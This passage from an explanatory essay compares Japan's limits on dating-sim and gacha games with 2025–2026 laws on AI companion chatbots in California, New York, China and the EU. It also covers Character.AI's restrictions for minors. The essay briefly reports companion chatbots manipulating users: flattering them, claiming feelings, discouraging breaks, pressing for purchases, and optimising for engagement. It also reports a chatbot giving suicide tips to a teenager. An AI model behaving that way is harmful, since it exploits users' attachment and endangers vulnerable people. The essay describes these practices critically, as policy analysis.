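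This objection is strong against limits on a character's personality. Someone who picks a "possessive boyfriend" has asked for possessiveness, and a company can leave that setting off by default and let adults turn it on. But users don't choose a reward model that picks whichever reply is most likely to keep them awake, and most don't know it exists. Choosing a jealous character also doesn't mean agreeing to a confusing cancellation page. Some users want to stop at eleven but, at eleven, want to carry on. A limit they set in advance puts the earlier choice ahead of the later one, but the user made both.

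In the United States, the objection is also constitutional. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that language models are legally indistinguishable from video games, which the Supreme Court has given full free-speech protection. The piece attacks an FTC proposal about the accuracy of chatbots, but its reasoning would apply to companions too. The 2011 ruling it cites struck down a California law against selling violent games to minors, so laws meant to protect children can still fail a free-speech challenge. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case about a boy's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that Character.AI's output was speech. The parties later settled, which left the question open.

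### How Japan limited games

In 1992 makers founded an industry body that reviews explicit computer games. It requires an adults-only label, checks that pictures are censored to comply with Japanese obscenity law, and requires makers to present characters in explicit scenes as adults. Critics object that many of these characters still look like school pupils. Since 2002 a separate organisation, CERO, has rated console games by age, from A for everyone to Z for adults only, based on their sexual content, violence, crime and language.

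None of these categories covers attachment. A game without explicit scenes can still make players cry, have a character reproach them for a missed date, or keep them in a relationship that has no ending.

The best-known limit on payment came in 2012 and concerned "complete gacha". In many phone games, players who collected a whole set of cards won a rare prize. If each card has the same chance *p* and the set contains *n* cards, the average number of draws is:

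draws needed = (1 / p) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

Collecting ten cards that each have a 1% chance per draw takes about 293 draws on average, or 88,000 yen at a hypothetical price of 300 yen per draw. The first card takes an average of 10 draws and the last takes 100. A player with nine cards therefore seems almost finished but, on average, still has about a third of the total cost to pay.

In May 2012, Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency announced that complete gacha broke an existing rule against offering prizes for collecting sets of cards. Major companies stopped using it within weeks, before the agency began enforcing the rule in July. Ordinary gacha remained legal, and the industry regulated it mainly through its own guidelines on publishing the odds. The ban protected players from one especially expensive way of getting a heroine's card, but it did not address why they wanted the card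 so much, and studios could still release a new one every two weeks.

### Laws for companion chatbots

Newer laws go further, because some of them restrict how a character may treat the user. This was the position in early December 2026.

| Rule | Design devices | Whom it protects | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Passing as human, long sessions, replies about self-harm | Everyone, with extra duties for known minors | Injured people can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
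| California, Adam's Law, main duties from July 2027 | Memory, notifications, session length, romance, flattery, appeals to return or pay | Under-18s | Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one; harmed children can sue |
| New York, companion law, in force since November 2025 | Passing as human, long sessions, replies about self-harm | Everyone | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |
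| New York, new law from January 2027 | Claimed feelings and relationships, flattery, secrecy | Under-18s | The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 and have a chatbot shut down |
| China, measures in force since July 2026 (devices as in the draft) | Dependence, obstacles to leaving, long sessions, sudden closures | Everyone, with extra rules for minors and older people | Regulators can order changes or suspend a service |
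| European Union, AI Act | Passing as human, harmful manipulation | Everyone | National authorities can impose fines |

#### California

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, humanlike replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship. It exempts a video game character that can talk only about the game and cannot discuss subjects such as mental health. The law therefore doesn't cover a scripted heroine, or one that runs on a language model but can discuss only her own story. The exemption no longer applies if she can discuss the player's real break-up.

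California's SB 243 gives adults little beyond a notice when they might mistake the chatbot for a human and a referral to crisis services if they mention suicide. Known minors also get a reminder every three hours to take a break. BillTrack50's *CA SB243* (2025) summarises what seems to be an earlier version, which would have barred unpredictable rewards that encourage excessive use. The final text doesn't bar these rewards, which are the feature closest to gacha.

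In 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, because it would "effectively ban" the technology for young people. A year later he signed Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after receiving tips from ChatGPT. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that even OpenAI supported the law.

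The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), covers many of the devices that companions share with dating sims. With a child, a chatbot's operator must take reasonable measures to stop it from:

- simulating romantic interest or claiming to have emotions
- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return often
- asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going
- claiming a special understanding of the child

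Memory and push notifications are off by default, and use is limited to one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent can change these settings. The list does not include affection scores, levels or daily rewards, but operators must also reduce any serious risks they find in their own assessments.

Under Adam's Law, an operator that does not determine its users' ages must give all of them the protections meant for children. An adult may therefore have to go through an age check to keep a romantic companion.

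The law may also leave children in California with less protection for six months. It deletes SB 243's special duties towards minors, apparently from 1 January 2027, but most of its own duties don't start until 1 July. It requires independent audits, but until 2032 it exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Dedicated companion apps earn far less than that, so the audits will mostly apply to large companies such as OpenAI and Google.

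#### New York

New York's older companion law requires a notice that the user is not talking to a human. According to the New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025), the notice is required at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the conversation continues. Both adults and children get these notices. A notice corrects the false belief that a companion is human, but it may do little for a user who loves Mika knowing that she is software.

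The new law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, bans a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for minors. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, these include outputs that flatter the user, make emotional appeals, or imply a personal or professional relationship. A chatbot that follows these rules can hardly present itself as a teenager's friend, let alone a girlfriend. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies will have to check users' ages by several methods, including at least one that does not depend on a government identity document.

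*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit group, who warns that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined. If a 15-year-old says she has failed an exam and the chatbot replies "that sounds hard", the reply is ordinary politeness, but a prosecutor might call it an emotional appeal. Companies may respond by making chatbots colder than the law requires or by excluding minors altogether. Teenagers who use a companion to practise difficult conversations would also lose that practice.

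#### The US federal government

In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the developer of Character.AI, to explain how they make money from engagement with their companion products, create characters and check for harm to children. The FTC can use such orders to study an industry without accusing anyone of wrongdoing, and the orders do not restrict any design technique.

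The agency's later steps on AI have not produced a rule for companions. Its July 2026 proposal concerns accuracy, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports on a wider safety inquiry. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults.

#### China

The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for humanlike AI services in December 2025. The draft prohibited companies from designing a service to replace users' social lives or make users dependent. It required the software to suggest a pause after two hours of continuous use and to let users leave without obstruction by pressing a button or typing a keyword. Companies also had to announce closures in advance, and minors needed a guardian's consent to use an emotional companion.

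Unlike the American laws for minors, this draft also applied its rules on dependence and leaving to adults. It came closer than any Japanese game rule to regulating attachment itself. When the final measures took effect, all users of Doubao and Qwen lost their characters, including adults who had been happy with them. A rule against dependence can therefore cause the loss that makes dependence painful, especially if companies find deleting characters easier than changing them.

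#### Europe

Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know that they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. The Act also bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, and authorities can fine a company up to 7% of its worldwide turnover for using them. A plea that keeps someone in a chat for another minute probably wouldn't break this rule, but a pattern that leads a vulnerable user to lose their job might. Regulators would have to show both the harm and its cause, which researchers have found difficult.

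Data protection law has had more effect so far. Italy's regulator followed its 2023 order against Replika with a €5 million fine. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) links the fine to inadequate age checks. European law also lets people request a copy of their personal data or ask a company to delete it, which already gives users there a legal basis for some control over a companion's memory. In November 2025, the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions in a non-binding resolution.

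### Character.AI's limits for minors

Some companies set age limits before a law required them. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. It offered them "Stories" instead, a format close to a visual novel in which they choose between options to advance an illustrated plot. This fits the view that open conversation carries the greater risk, although the company was also facing lawsuits and had not published a comparison of the two formats.

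Character.AI's developer is in bankruptcy, and in an October 2026 court filing, 40 attorneys general asked for protections in any sale of the business (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). They argue that its limits for minors are incomplete and voluntary, and that a buyer could reverse them. The company also holds private conversations about users' mental health and relationships. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, reports that 2.1 million American accounts belong to people who gave their age as under 18, and that the coalition wants any buyer to respect users' choices to opt out. A buyer that reopened the old chats to teenagers in New York after 1 January would have to comply with the state's new law, but in a state without such a law it could reopen them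 by changing the company's policy.
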